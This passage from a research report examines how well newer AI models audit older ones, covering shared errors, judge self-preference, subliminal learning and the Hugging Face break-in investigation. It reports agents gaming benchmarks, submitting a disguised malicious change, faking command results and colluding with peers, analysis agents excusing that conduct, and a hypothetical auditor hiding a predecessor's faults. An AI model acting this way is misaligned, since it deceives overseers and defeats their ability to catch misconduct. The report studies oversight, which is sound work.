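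The final models beat the original in 20 of 24 cases. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, the Opus 4.8 agent raised the target's score from 12% to 46%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, both Claude agents lowered the score from 61%, one to 56% and the other to 52%.

Copying Claude Opus 4.8 could explain much of the improvement, since it supplied the worked solutions for all four agents. A model without chat training can also learn a lot from almost any well-formed example of an agent at work, and the experiment had no control model trained on an equal amount of untargeted data. Comparing the agents with each other is more informative because they all used Opus 4.8. Their scores on the AIME 2026 problems ranged from 33% to 53%, which suggests that the choice of data mattered, although each agent had only one run per benchmark.

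The agents weren't good at learning from their results. In 10 of the 24 cases, no later attempt beat the first. Of the 23 runs that continued after their best score, 18 ended on a worse one. Anyone using such an agent should keep every version of the target, choose the best using one set of questions, and report its score on another set. Meng and colleagues used the same questions for both, so their final scores may be somewhat too high.

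They also had an agent running on Kimi K2.6 try to improve that same model, which scored 33% on a set of 100 software tasks. Training on the agent's first usable dataset lowered the score to 8%, partly because the agent's conversion program had dropped the results of tool calls. Better data raised it to 21%. The agent then trained a copy on a single very short example, with settings that changed almost nothing, and that copy scored 22%. So much of the drop from 33% must have come from chance or something else in the set-up, not the training data. Without this control, an auditor would probably have kept blaming the data.

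### Anthropic's ban on copying

In August 2026, Anthropic described automated researchers that worked under a rule against copying. Teams of five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to fix ten kinds of failure in small open-weight models, including two from 2024, Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.2. The auditor was newer than these two targets, but it came from a different developer.

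The agents could not train a target on their own outputs, on those of any other frontier model, or on data from any model larger than the target. They could not use benchmark questions either. Before each training run, a separate copy of Opus 4.8 read the code and rejected it if it broke these rules. The agents used text that the target itself had written in 74% of their methods.

Anthropic scored each method by how much of the possible improvement it achieved:

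share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A target that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap. For each failure, the agents worked on three to five benchmarks, and Anthropic combined the share of the gap closed on each using a geometric mean. This mean falls to zero if any benchmark fails to improve. Anthropic reports that the best methods closed from 26% of the gap for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking.

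Those figures come from the benchmarks that the agents were trying to improve, and each is the best of many attempts. Stronger evidence comes from ten further benchmarks, one for each failure, that the agents never saw. The top method beat the untrained target on all ten. The methods that Anthropic then selected also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and the retrained targets behaved better in Petri audits for almost every failure.

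The retrained models' scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Anthropic rejected methods that clearly damaged general ability, but its tests were small and could usually detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points.

Anthropic also found that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance, and in 10 it wrote training data that imitated a benchmark's format. None of the 39 became a reported method.

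Because of the ban, the results probably don't come from imitating a stronger model. But they aren't good evidence of gaps in the original data either. When Anthropic restricted what the agents could change, the training objective mattered more than the data, and larger training sets didn't improve scores. A sycophantic model may have seen plenty of honest answers and still learned that agreeing earns a higher reward.

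### When the training data is open to inspection

An auditor with access to the training data can look there directly for the cause of a model's behaviour. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, METR called for independent investigators to have this access. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to be able to run prompt-based classifiers over the data, for example to count how often similar incidents occurred during training. For a deeper investigation, METR suggests removing parts of the data to see how the model's behaviour changes.

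A classifier of this kind is a language model given a written description of what to look for, and it doesn't need to be large. Li and colleagues label training text with compact models such as Qwen3-30B-A3B, which they found better than conventional text classifiers at distinguishing a passage's topic from the skill it demonstrates. They check samples by hand.

As with transcripts, false alarms can outnumber real cases when the behaviour is rare, so people would have to read a sample of the flagged examples before trusting the count.

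Even an accurate count of the examples doesn't establish whether they contributed to the bad behaviour. To test that, the investigators can train one copy of the model without them and another without an equal number of randomly chosen examples. If the behaviour becomes rarer only in the first copy, the examples contributed to it. If nothing changes, they may still have contributed, because other examples could produce the same behaviour.

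Repeating a large model's entire training would rarely be affordable. Investigators could instead repeat a later stage, such as a reinforcement learning run they suspect, or use a smaller model, though its results would be less certain to apply to the large one. METR also wants investigations to establish whether the developer's planned remedy would reliably address the cause. A developer that deletes the suspect examples and retrains still has to test the new model, because training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned, as *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso and colleagues, 2026) showed.

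## Measuring whether auditor and target make the same mistakes

An auditor that answers 90% of questions correctly can still miss a large share of a weaker target's mistakes. Its value depends on how often it is right when the target is wrong, which overall accuracy doesn't measure.

Suppose a target and an auditor each answer the same 1,000 four-option multiple-choice questions. The target gets 200 wrong and the auditor gets 100 wrong. The auditor flags every question on which their answers differ. The numbers are invented, and the two columns differ only in how the errors overlap.

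| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Target's errors that the auditor also gets wrong | 20 of 200 (10%) | 80 of 200 (40%) |
| Target's errors that the auditor endorses by giving the same wrong answer | about 7 (3%) | 48 (24%) |
| Target's errors flagged | 193 | 152 |
| Correct answers wrongly flagged | 80 | 20 |
| Share of flags that are real | 71% | 88% |

The auditor's overall accuracy is 90% in both columns. With independent errors, it misses 10% of the questions the target misses, the same rate as on other questions, and picks the target's wrong option in a third of those cases. In the second column, it misses 40% of these questions and picks the target's wrong option in 60% of those cases.

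The auditor that shares errors with the target misses seven times as many mistakes, but its flags are more often right because it makes fewer errors on questions that the target answered correctly. Someone who checked only the flags would probably prefer this auditor.

A large gap in ability limits how many of the target's errors a stronger auditor can endorse, because it can't endorse more errors than it makes. If the target makes 200 errors, an auditor that makes 100 can endorse at most half of them, and one that makes 20 can endorse at most a tenth. This is a good reason to choose a much stronger auditor, even one from the target's own family.

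### Chance-adjusted agreement

Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a similarity score:

score = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two models with the same accuracies would agree if their errors were independent. For accuracies a₁ and a₂ and questions with k options:

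expected agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (k − 1)

With accuracies of 0.8 and 0.9 and four options, the expected agreement between independent models is 0.72 + 0.02/3, or about 0.727. If the two models agree on 80% of the questions, the score is (0.80 − 0.727) / (1 − 0.727), or about 0.27. A score of 0 means they agree as often as independent models would, and 1 means they always agree. In the shared-errors column above, the models agree on 82.8% of questions and score 0.37.

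Goel and colleagues' full measure, CAPA, uses the probability each model assigns to each option. To get the observed agreement, they multiply the two models' probabilities for each option, add up the products and average over all questions. They replace accuracy with the average probability on the correct option. Using probabilities matters when models are unsure. If one model splits its probability 51 to 49 between two options and the other splits it 49 to 51, they choose different answers, but their observed agreement is about 0.5 instead of 0. When the probabilities aren't available, one can assign 1 to the chosen answer and 0 to the rest, as in the example.

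Auditors with the same score can endorse different numbers of the target's errors. Among the pairs that agree on 80% of questions, one auditor might choose the same wrong option as the target on 50 of the target's 200 errors. Another might be wrong on 100 of them but always choose a different wrong option, and so endorse none. Both score 0.27. An audit report should therefore give both the score and the share of the target's errors that the auditor endorses.

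The highest possible score also depends on the two models' accuracies. If one model is 80% accurate and the other 90%, they can agree on at most 90% of questions, which caps the score at 0.63. A newer auditor and an older target may therefore score lower than two equally accurate models just because their accuracies differ.

### What similarity does to supervision

Goel and colleagues tested whether AI judges favour models that resemble them. Nine judges, who were not shown the correct answers, marked free-text answers from 39 models to questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard test covering 14 subjects. The researchers measured similarity separately, on multiple-choice versions of the questions. Judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. Much of this correlation arose because more accurate models also resembled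 the judges more. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama was more accurate than Qwen2.5-7B on the multiple-choice questions (51% against 41%).

They also had small models label training data for larger ones, across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The larger models gained 7.4 percentage points on average, and gained more when the two models' errors differed more. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the gap in accuracy. In these experiments the weaker model supervised the stronger one, so the result applies to newer auditors only by analogy, in that a supervisor can add the most where it has knowledge the other model lacks.

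Their third, less encouraging result was that the errors of more accurate models were more alike. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with others in its band, leaving out pairs from the same developer. If the trend continues, finding an independent auditor will get harder as models improve. However, comparing models of similar accuracy doesn't show how much a strong new model's errors overlap with a weak old one's.

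### How much the errors overlap

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measures how often models make the same mistakes, using more than 350 models. On Stanford's HELM leaderboard, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. On that leaderboard, sharing a developer added about 7 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture added about 8.

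The same study used one model's answers as the answer key for judging other models. Each judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, particularly those from its own developer. Such overestimation requires substantial overlap in errors. In the example above, the target's true accuracy is 80%. An auditor with independent errors would mark it at 72.7%, because the auditor's mistakes count against the target, while the auditor with shared errors would mark it at 82.8%. Each judge was its developer's most accurate model, so in some cases a newer model was probably marking an older one, but the study doesn't separate the results by generation.

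Other studies report the correlation between two models' errors, ρ, which is 0 when the errors are independent. An auditor can convert it into a more useful number. If the auditor's error rate is eₐ and the target's is eₜ, the share of the target's errors that the auditor also gets wrong is:

eₐ + ρ √[eₐ(1 − eₐ)(1 − eₜ) / eₜ]

For error rates of 10% and 20%, this comes to 0.1 + 0.6ρ. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, found an average ρ of 0.47 between models from different families and 0.52 between Qwen models of different sizes. At those correlations, the auditor would be wrong on 38% or 41% of the target's errors, so the 40% in the example is realistic, and using an auditor from a different family would barely help.

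*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* found a similar result when 15 open-weight models judged whether claims were true. In one comparison, pairing models from different families lowered ρ from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. The models' individual error rates also matter, so a more independent auditor can be a worse choice if it makes more mistakes.

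The formula gives fairly favorable results for audits of much weaker models. If ρ is 0.3 and the auditor errs 10% of the time, the auditor is wrong on 37% of the errors of an equally accurate target, but on only 19% of the errors of a target that is wrong half the time. These studies don't establish whether ρ stays the same across such a gap in accuracy.

### Open-ended answers

Most of these results come from multiple-choice questions or true-or-false claims, while auditors usually review code, essays or long transcripts. The question format can overstate how often auditor and target share mistakes, because a short list of options makes wrong answers more likely to coincide. It can also understate it, because an auditor can flag an error by a lucky guess.

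Josef Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested how format affects models' answers to 79 graduate-level science questions. In multiple-choice format, every question was answered correctly by at least one model. When Chen asked for free-text answers instead, all the models failed on the same 10 questions. The first result is weak evidence about shared ignorance, because when many models choose among four options, at least one is nearly always right by luck. The second may overstate shared ignorance, since some questions probably became ambiguous without their options, and a panel of five language models did the grading.

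Chen also tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. All 67 failed the same 17 of 330 problems (5.2%), but the grading may be responsible for much of this apparent shared weakness. Liu gave Qwen3-235B 12 attempts at each of the 500 problems, and it solved all but 7 at least once. It therefore solved at least 10 of Chen's 17 problems, even though it is weaker than the best models Chen tested. Liu's grader checked whether answers were mathematically equivalent, whereas Chen's matched the final boxed answer.

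### When the question is at fault

If the answer key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer appear to share a mistake. Suppose that faulty answer keys account for 20 of the 48 endorsed errors in the example. Removing those 20 questions, 2% of the total, would cut the share of errors the auditor endorses by a third, from 24% to 16% (28 of 180).

Errors in the answer keys could also make models' mistakes look more alike as the models improve. Two perfect models would disagree with the key only where it was wrong, and they would always do so together. On Goel and colleagues' measure they would score 1, the same as two models with identical flaws. Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose only slightly on harder questions, so difficulty probably doesn't explain their trend, but that check doesn't test for wrong keys. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026)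 found problems with the answer key of MMLU-Pro, one of the two benchmarks behind the trend.

The problem is severe on some tests. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists examine questions on which every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol had been marked wrong. On three benchmarks drawn from public sources, 148 of the 152 cases involved faults in the question, the answer key or the grading. One grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the key had √6P/18, which is equal. Questions on which every attempt is marked wrong are the most likely to be faulty, so the proportion would be lower among errors in general. But a test of shared mistakes also concentrates on such questions.

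Medical benchmarks contain similarly faulty questions. In *From Small to Large* (2026), all twelve models got the same 107 questions wrong. One of these questions refers to a missing figure, and another has a garbled correct option. No clinician has yet confirmed how many of the 107 are defective.

Some shared errors are real, however. Liu examined the six science questions on which four models from different families all gave the same answer, which was marked wrong. Two were grading faults, but in the other four the models had made the same assumption or omission. In one, for instance, they all counted a particle's revolutions in an accelerator the same way and got 2,500, where the answer key has 3,536.

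Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used questions with 100 human labels each, so careless mistakes in the answer key are unlikely. All nine judges disagreed with the majority label on 51 of 1,000 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Some of these questions may still have no single right answer. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* gives cleaner evidence because it used a set of simple factual statements with almost no labelling mistakes, and errors were still correlated (0.28 for the models' written verdicts).

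### Difficult questions and tempting answers

Valid questions can also produce overlapping errors without any shared flaw in the models. Suppose half of the questions are easy and neither model gets them wrong. On the hard half, the target errs 40% of the time and the auditor 20%, independently. Their overall error rates are then 20% and 10%, but the auditor is wrong on 20% of the questions the target gets wrong, twice its overall rate. The auditor really does miss more of the target's errors in this case, and replacing it with another equally capable model wouldn't necessarily change that.

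Some wrong answers are also more tempting than others. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This agreement may come from how the questions were written as much as from shared training. The order of the options can matter too. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) found that the largest pattern in 24 models' errors, apart from overall skill, was a preference for certain answer letters. This pattern depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B. Rotating the options is an easy way to detect such a preference.

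Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, tried to separate these effects from a closer dependence between two models. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each pair, they estimated a question's difficulty, d, from the share of the other 16 models that got it wrong. They then averaged the following over all questions:

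(1 − d) × (B − p₁p₂)

B is 1 if both models failed and 0 otherwise, and p₁ and p₂ are their expected chances of failing a question that hard. The factor 1 − d gives more weight to easy questions, where a joint failure is more suspicious. A second measure counts how often two models choose the same wrong option, adjusted for how tempting that option was to other models.

Both measures helped predict which models a judge would be too lenient towards. Their correlations with leniency were 0.51 and 0.52, and were still 0.44 and 0.46 on MATH-500, which isn't multiple choice. Simple agreement on wrong answers, which is similar to what the 60% figure from HELM measures, had no significant correlation with leniency (−0.11). Someone choosing between auditors should therefore compare each one's overlap with the target against that of other models on the same questions.

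### From one generation to the next

None of these studies isolates the overlap between an older model and its successors. Kuai and colleagues report "cross-generation" links, but their main example connects GPT-5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are recent models from three developers.

*ProbeLLM* (2026) follows one developer's models over several generations. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.2, the average error rate on its tests fell from 75% to 29%, and the number of distinct groups of failures fell from 16 to 5. This suggests that a newer model has lost many of an older one's weaknesses. But the totals don't show whether the older models also had the remaining failures. A newer auditor would be likely to overlook failures that it shares with an older model.

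In *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a model's family explained about 31% of the variation in cheating rates among 44 model versions. All six Kimi versions cheated in at least 78% of episodes. Claude versions varied more. Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 never cheated, while the others averaged 51%. These rates don't measure shared mistakes, because two models can cheat equally often on entirely different tasks. They also don't show whether a model that cheats is worse at noticing cheating.

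A direct measurement would start with questions that the older model gets wrong and whose answers people have checked. The newer model would answer them without seeing the older model's answers, and the researcher would count how often it gave the same wrong answer. If that rate were 24%, about 200 errors would be enough to estimate it to within 6 percentage points. Collecting 200 errors takes about 1,000 questions if the older model errs on 20% of them, but 10,000 if it errs on 2%.

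The researcher should then show the newer model the older one's answers and ask it to review them, as it would in an audit. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* warns that errors may be more correlated when one model judges another's output than when both judge the same fixed claims. An auditor that answers a question correctly on its own might still accept a persuasive wrong answer.

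## Why an auditor may inherit or excuse its target's faults

Measures of shared error show that two models fail together but not why, and the remedy depends on the cause. Switching to another company's auditor should help if the auditor and target share base weights, but not much if every company's models learned the same faults from similar data.

### Shared training data

Facchini's study of start-up funding found a bias shared by models from five companies. Facchini ran the audit in September 2025 and again in September and October 2026, making 248,400 calls in total. In all 16 runs on the original pitch, the models gave more money to founders from Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua than to founders from less prestigious universities.

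The table shows how much more each older model and its successor invested on average in founders from the elite universities:

| Developer | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1: €12,966 | GPT-5.6 Sol: €24,987 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash: €32,141 | Gemini 3.7 Flash: €21,051 |
| DeepSeek | V3.1: €31,421 | V4 Pro: €75,055 |
| Mistral | Large 2411: €24,084 | Large 2512: €19,691 |

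Facchini tested OpenAI's two models on the same day, but the other older models went through the audit a year before their successors, so the change of model may not explain the whole difference. After correction for the number of tests, only DeepSeek's change was statistically significant.

DeepSeek's bias also shifted from how much money founders received toward whether they were funded at all. V3.1 funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others, and gave those it funded about €30,000 more. V4 Pro funded them 33 points more often but gave them only about €9,000 more. An auditor who relied on the older model's results would have focused on the amounts and missed most of the newer model's bias.

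Facchini's explanation is that the models were trained on similar data, which reflects investors' past preference for elite degrees. The study didn't test this directly, but the bias was widespread, which fits this explanation. Claude Fable 5.1, which had no predecessor in the study, also favoured founders with elite degrees. When six models each judged six different pitches, the bias appeared in 33 of the 36 combinations. Facchini doesn't claim that the preference is unfair, since an elite degree might predict success.

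None of these models reviewed another's decisions. But if someone asked GPT-5.6 Sol whether GPT-4.1's investments looked reasonable, it would probably judge them with the same preference, and so would an auditor from any of the other four companies.

Facchini's method largely avoids this problem. An auditor can write pairs of founder profiles that differ in one detail, run them through the target and have ordinary software compare the results, so the auditor's own view of a sensible investment doesn't affect the comparison. But the auditor still has to think of varying the university, and a model that takes the value of a Harvard degree for granted might not.

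### Audit results that expire

GPT-4.1 was the only original model that Facchini could still test under its old name. That name is supposed to refer to one fixed version, and the prompts were identical in both years, but the overall pattern of nine effects, covering the founder's university, gender and origin, had changed significantly. In 2025 the model gave founders with French names noticeably more than those with White American names, and a year later that difference had gone.

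No single effect passed the study's strictest test, so the evidence supports a change in the overall pattern. A repeat five weeks later detected no change, which makes random variation a less likely explanation. Facchini couldn't determine whether OpenAI had changed how it ran the model or had put a different model behind the name. The 2025 software hadn't recorded which model the server reported using.

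Some models are unstable over much shorter periods. GPT-5.6 Sol's preference for elite founders halved in five weeks, but it had varied by almost as much within a single run, so Facchini doesn't interpret the drop as lasting.

Facchini recommends recording the model version with every response and repeating an audit whenever the model changes, instead of on a fixed schedule. The companies in the study gave between zero and six months' notice of changes. The auditor's version also needs to be recorded, and its error rate measured again whenever it changes, because the earlier measurement can go out of date.

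### Training on a predecessor's outputs

A model trained on another model's writing can pick up traits that the writing doesn't mention. Cloud and colleagues described this in 2025 and called it *subliminal learning*. In a typical experiment, researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and have it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They remove anything that isn't a number, then train a "student" on what remains. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it says "cat" more often than before.

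Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) summarise the original explanation in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. If teacher and student start from the same weights, then under certain conditions, training the student to imitate any of the teacher's outputs also moves its weights in the direction the teacher's weights moved. The student becomes more like the teacher in general, including in ways unrelated to numbers.

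Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with different starting weights. Tang and colleagues found some in experiments with small models under many training settings. They counted a run as successful if the student became more likely than any of the comparison students to name the target animal. The comparison students had trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference.

| What teacher and student shared | Successful runs | Median increase in successful runs |
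|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of the training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of the training data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

The first four rows come from versions of Pythia with 160 million parameters. Transfer is usually much weaker without a shared base, but there were exceptions, including an increase of 61 points in one pair that shared neither starting weights nor data order, so a shared base is not strictly necessary.

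Skills can pass between models in the same way. *Beyond Owls* (2026) trained a fresh copy of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on answers to unrelated instructions from a version that had learned to count letters. The copy's accuracy at counting letters rose by 16.8 percentage points, or by 32.5 in a variant that trained only part of the network. A student built on a different base model, Nemotron, reached 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control.

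The effect is also fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it appeared when they trained a small adapter but disappeared when they trained all the weights. It depended on the system prompt too. One student model named wolves in 50.4% of its answers under the prompt it had trained with and 12.9% with no system prompt, compared with 8.9% before training. Tang and colleagues did get the effect while training all the weights of a small Pythia model, so adapters aren't always necessary.

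Subliminal learning happens while training changes a model's weights, so an auditor that only reads the target's transcripts doesn't acquire traits this way. The risk applies to an auditor built from the same base model as the target and trained on the target's outputs. That could include a successor model if its developer reused the old base and trained on the old model's answers. Removing every visible mention of the fault from those answers wouldn't reliably protect the auditor.

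Even then, a model that has a trait may still report it in another model. These experiments measured whether a student preferred wolves or cats, but didn't test whether it could spot that preference in another model's answers.

This hidden route matters less if the auditor and its target have different base models, but the auditor can still pick up faults through ordinary imitation. A model trained on text that often mentions goblins can learn to mention them too, whatever its starting weights.

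Rewriting the training data may not be enough to prevent transfer. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites earlier findings that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroys the hidden signal. But when Tang and colleagues replaced every number with a random one, keeping only how often the teacher used each number, 40% to 92% of the effect remained in Pythia models and 5% to 36% in OLMo models. It is safer to choose an auditor with a different base model and keep the target's outputs out of the auditor's training data.

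### Favouring related models

A judge that gives its own answers high marks may be biased, or its answers may be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) separates the two by comparing the judge's score for its own answer with a reference score that stands in for the answer's true quality. If the judge gives itself 8 and the reference score is 7, the extra point counts as bias.

*Play Favorites* (2025) also controlled for quality. GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers too highly, while weaker Claude models showed almost no such bias and Llama 3 8B scored its own too low. GPT and Claude judges favoured other models from their own families, but Llama and Mistral judges didn't.

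*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily answer quality can distort these results. Judges from four open-weight families, Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi, chose between pairs of answers in 9,312 trials. Each judge saw answers from another model in its family and from other families, but never its own. The Qwen judge preferred Qwen's answers 62% of the time, counting ties as half, and those of the other families 46% of the time on average. The other three judges also preferred Qwen's answers, 54.4% of the time, so only 7.6 points of that 16-point gap were specific to the Qwen judge.

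The correction worked in the opposite direction for Yi, whose answers were the weakest. Its judge seemed to have no bias before the correction, but it preferred Yi's answers 7.6 points more often than the other judges did. This gap averaged 6.7 points across the four families. Llama's was the smallest at 3.4 points, though *Play Favorites* had found no family bias in Llama judges.

Awuni and colleagues also had people label some of the pairs without knowing which model wrote each answer. Controlling for these labels didn't reduce the family effect. The check is imperfect because the two people whose labels they used agreed on only 266 of 400 pairs.

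Familiar wording may explain much of the bias. Each token of an answer from the judge's own model family was about twice as predictable to the judge as a token from another family, and accounting for this cut the estimated family effect by 61%. An auditor could have a third model reword the answers before comparing them, although rewording might remove the fault the auditor is looking for. The judge also chose a different winner in 55.4% of pairs when the researchers swapped the order of the answers, so anyone using such a judge should run each comparison in both orders.

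These judges and the models they judged were from roughly the same generation. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), larger judges assessed smaller models, which is a little closer to auditing an older model. Gemma gave its smaller relative a win rate 3.8% higher than other judges did, and Llama gave its relative one 2.6% higher. A bias of this size could change a close ranking. It is weaker evidence about whether a judge would overlook serious misconduct, since the judges only had to choose the better of two answers.

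### Reviewing an action as one's own

Models can be much more lenient when they review their own work in the conversation where they produced it. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested ten models by presenting the same action either in the model's own earlier turn or in a user's message at the start of a new conversation.

When models rated code patches in a new conversation, they separated working patches from broken ones almost perfectly (AUROC 0.99). The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the patch was in the model's earlier turn, and to 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the patch in the same response. The models mainly overrated broken patches. In another test, where comments hidden in the code had led a model to write something unsafe, this bias made approval five times as likely. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of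 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak was its own earlier action.

Simply telling the model that it had written the work had little effect on the bias, as did giving it more room to reason. The bias shrank or disappeared when another model had produced the action. A newer auditor should therefore be less prone to it when reading an older model's transcript, provided that it receives the transcript as material to review in a new conversation. Switching an agent to a newer model halfway through a task and asking it to check the work so far is best avoided, because the older model's actions would appear as its own.

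Khullar and colleagues point out that a reviewer tested only on code from other models may look reliable but still review its own code too leniently in use.

### Adopting the target's point of view

The investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, shows how an auditor can excuse misconduct even when it has the evidence. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI in July and August 2026. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and tens of thousands of messages that the agents had sent each other. *Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) compares the transcripts alone to 10,000 novels.

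Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) gave most of the reading for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents used about $400,000 worth of computing credits supplied by OpenAI and wrote well over a thousand pages. The investigators report that GPT-5.6 Sol "would often uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent" whose transcript it was reading.

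An agent had submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project under a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent that wrote this up didn't make clear that the change was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had a second analysis agent review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because the agent behind the change had approval from "the board", which was the message board where the agents were planning the attack. Albergotti compares this to giving a bank robber the benefit of the doubt because the other robbers had approved the robbery.

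Wijk and colleagues don't say how often this happened, and they didn't test why. One plausible reason is that the transcripts contained the agents' reasoning, so the analysis agents read a justification beside almost every action. A summary that uses the target's vocabulary, such as "the board", can easily repeat its excuses too. The second review didn't help because another copy of the same model repeated the mistake more strongly.

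The analysis agents also made more ordinary errors. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Some of the evidence was also false, because at least 96 transcripts contained command results that the agents had faked. GPT-5.6 Sol missed some of these fakes. The investigators found only fakes that were small, obvious tests, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones.

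Wijk and colleagues think that a reasonable person with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of these errors. They also say the investigation would have been impossible in the time available without AI. They checked what they could by hand but had to rely heavily on the analysis agents. They warn that their account may be too charitable to the agents under investigation. It may also exaggerate how impressive and well coordinated those agents were.

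Changing the prompts improved the results somewhat. An auditor could also make two passes. In the first, it would see only the target's commands and their results, and compare them with what the task allowed. In the second, it would read the target's reasoning to find out why it took those actions. Wherever the target claims permission, the auditor should name who gave it and check that they had the authority to give it.

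### Whether a later generation would be less charitable

This case did not involve a newer model auditing an older one. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal OpenAI research model, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol itself. Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, described the analysis agents as "similarly capable" to the agents they investigated.

A more capable auditor would probably be less likely to mistake a message board for a body that can authorise something. It might also keep better track of a long transcript and notice more of the faked results. But some of the auditor's charity towards its target may be a habit from training, in which models learn to be helpful and to give people the benefit of the doubt. Greater ability wouldn't necessarily remove that habit, and could make the excuses more convincing. The repeat of METR's MALT test is limited evidence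 on this, because newer auditors did about as well as GPT-5 and the test didn't measure whether they accepted the target's excuses.

Researchers could measure this with a fairly inexpensive experiment. They would take transcripts of confirmed misconduct and make two versions of each, one with the target's justifications and one without, leaving the actions unchanged. They would then ask auditors from several generations to rate how serious the misconduct was. If the gap between the two ratings shrank with each generation, newer auditors would be getting better at resisting the target's account. The experiment should also include justified actions, because an auditor that ignored every explanation would also have no gap.

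### An auditor with aims of its own

All the causes so far could lead an honest auditor to make a mistake. An auditor might also recognise a fault and deliberately leave it out of its report. In *digital pantograph*, Sloan imagines a model that searches its "cousins'" transcripts for misdeeds and "could easily refuse to snitch".

To excuse its target's faults deliberately, an auditor would need an aim that an honest report would frustrate, and would have to realise this and be able to mislead the report's readers. A newer model might have a reason to protect its predecessor if it had inherited the same fault, because finding the fault in the old model would lead the developer to look for it in the new one. A more capable auditor would find it easier to work this out and to write a convincing report.

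The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that a newer model would aim to excuse an older one's faults. A model can share a fault with its predecessor without knowing about it or wanting to keep it. It also has no obvious reason to care about an older model just because the same company made both.

The Hugging Face investigation offers some direct but inconclusive evidence. Wijk and colleagues didn't notice GPT-5.6 Sol lying in its analysis, but they couldn't rule it out and weren't confident they would have detected it. In the case of the malicious change, they found no specific evidence that either analysis agent had intentionally played down the deception.

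They had reason to be concerned, because GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack, and agents in the incident often helped their "peers", sometimes by giving up their own chance of completing a task. Only a handful appear to have considered alerting a person, and none did. But an auditor instructed to report misconduct is in a different position from those agents, which were working alongside others with similar goals and, according to an OpenAI researcher, had learned in training to collaborate in some situations.

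Part of this evidence is also circular. The investigators found few signs that the agents had tried to deceive people, but GPT-5.6 Sol ran the searches behind that finding. If it had concealed deception by other agents, the result could have looked much the same.

Leniency could produce the same omissions as deliberate protection, as Khullar and colleagues note about models that review their own work. One test is to give an auditor the same transcript twice, labelled once as its predecessor's work and once as a competitor's. A consistently milder report on the predecessor would be worrying, though it could come from ordinary favouritism rather than deliberate protection. No difference would be only weakly reassuring, since the auditor might recognise the target from its style and ignore the label.

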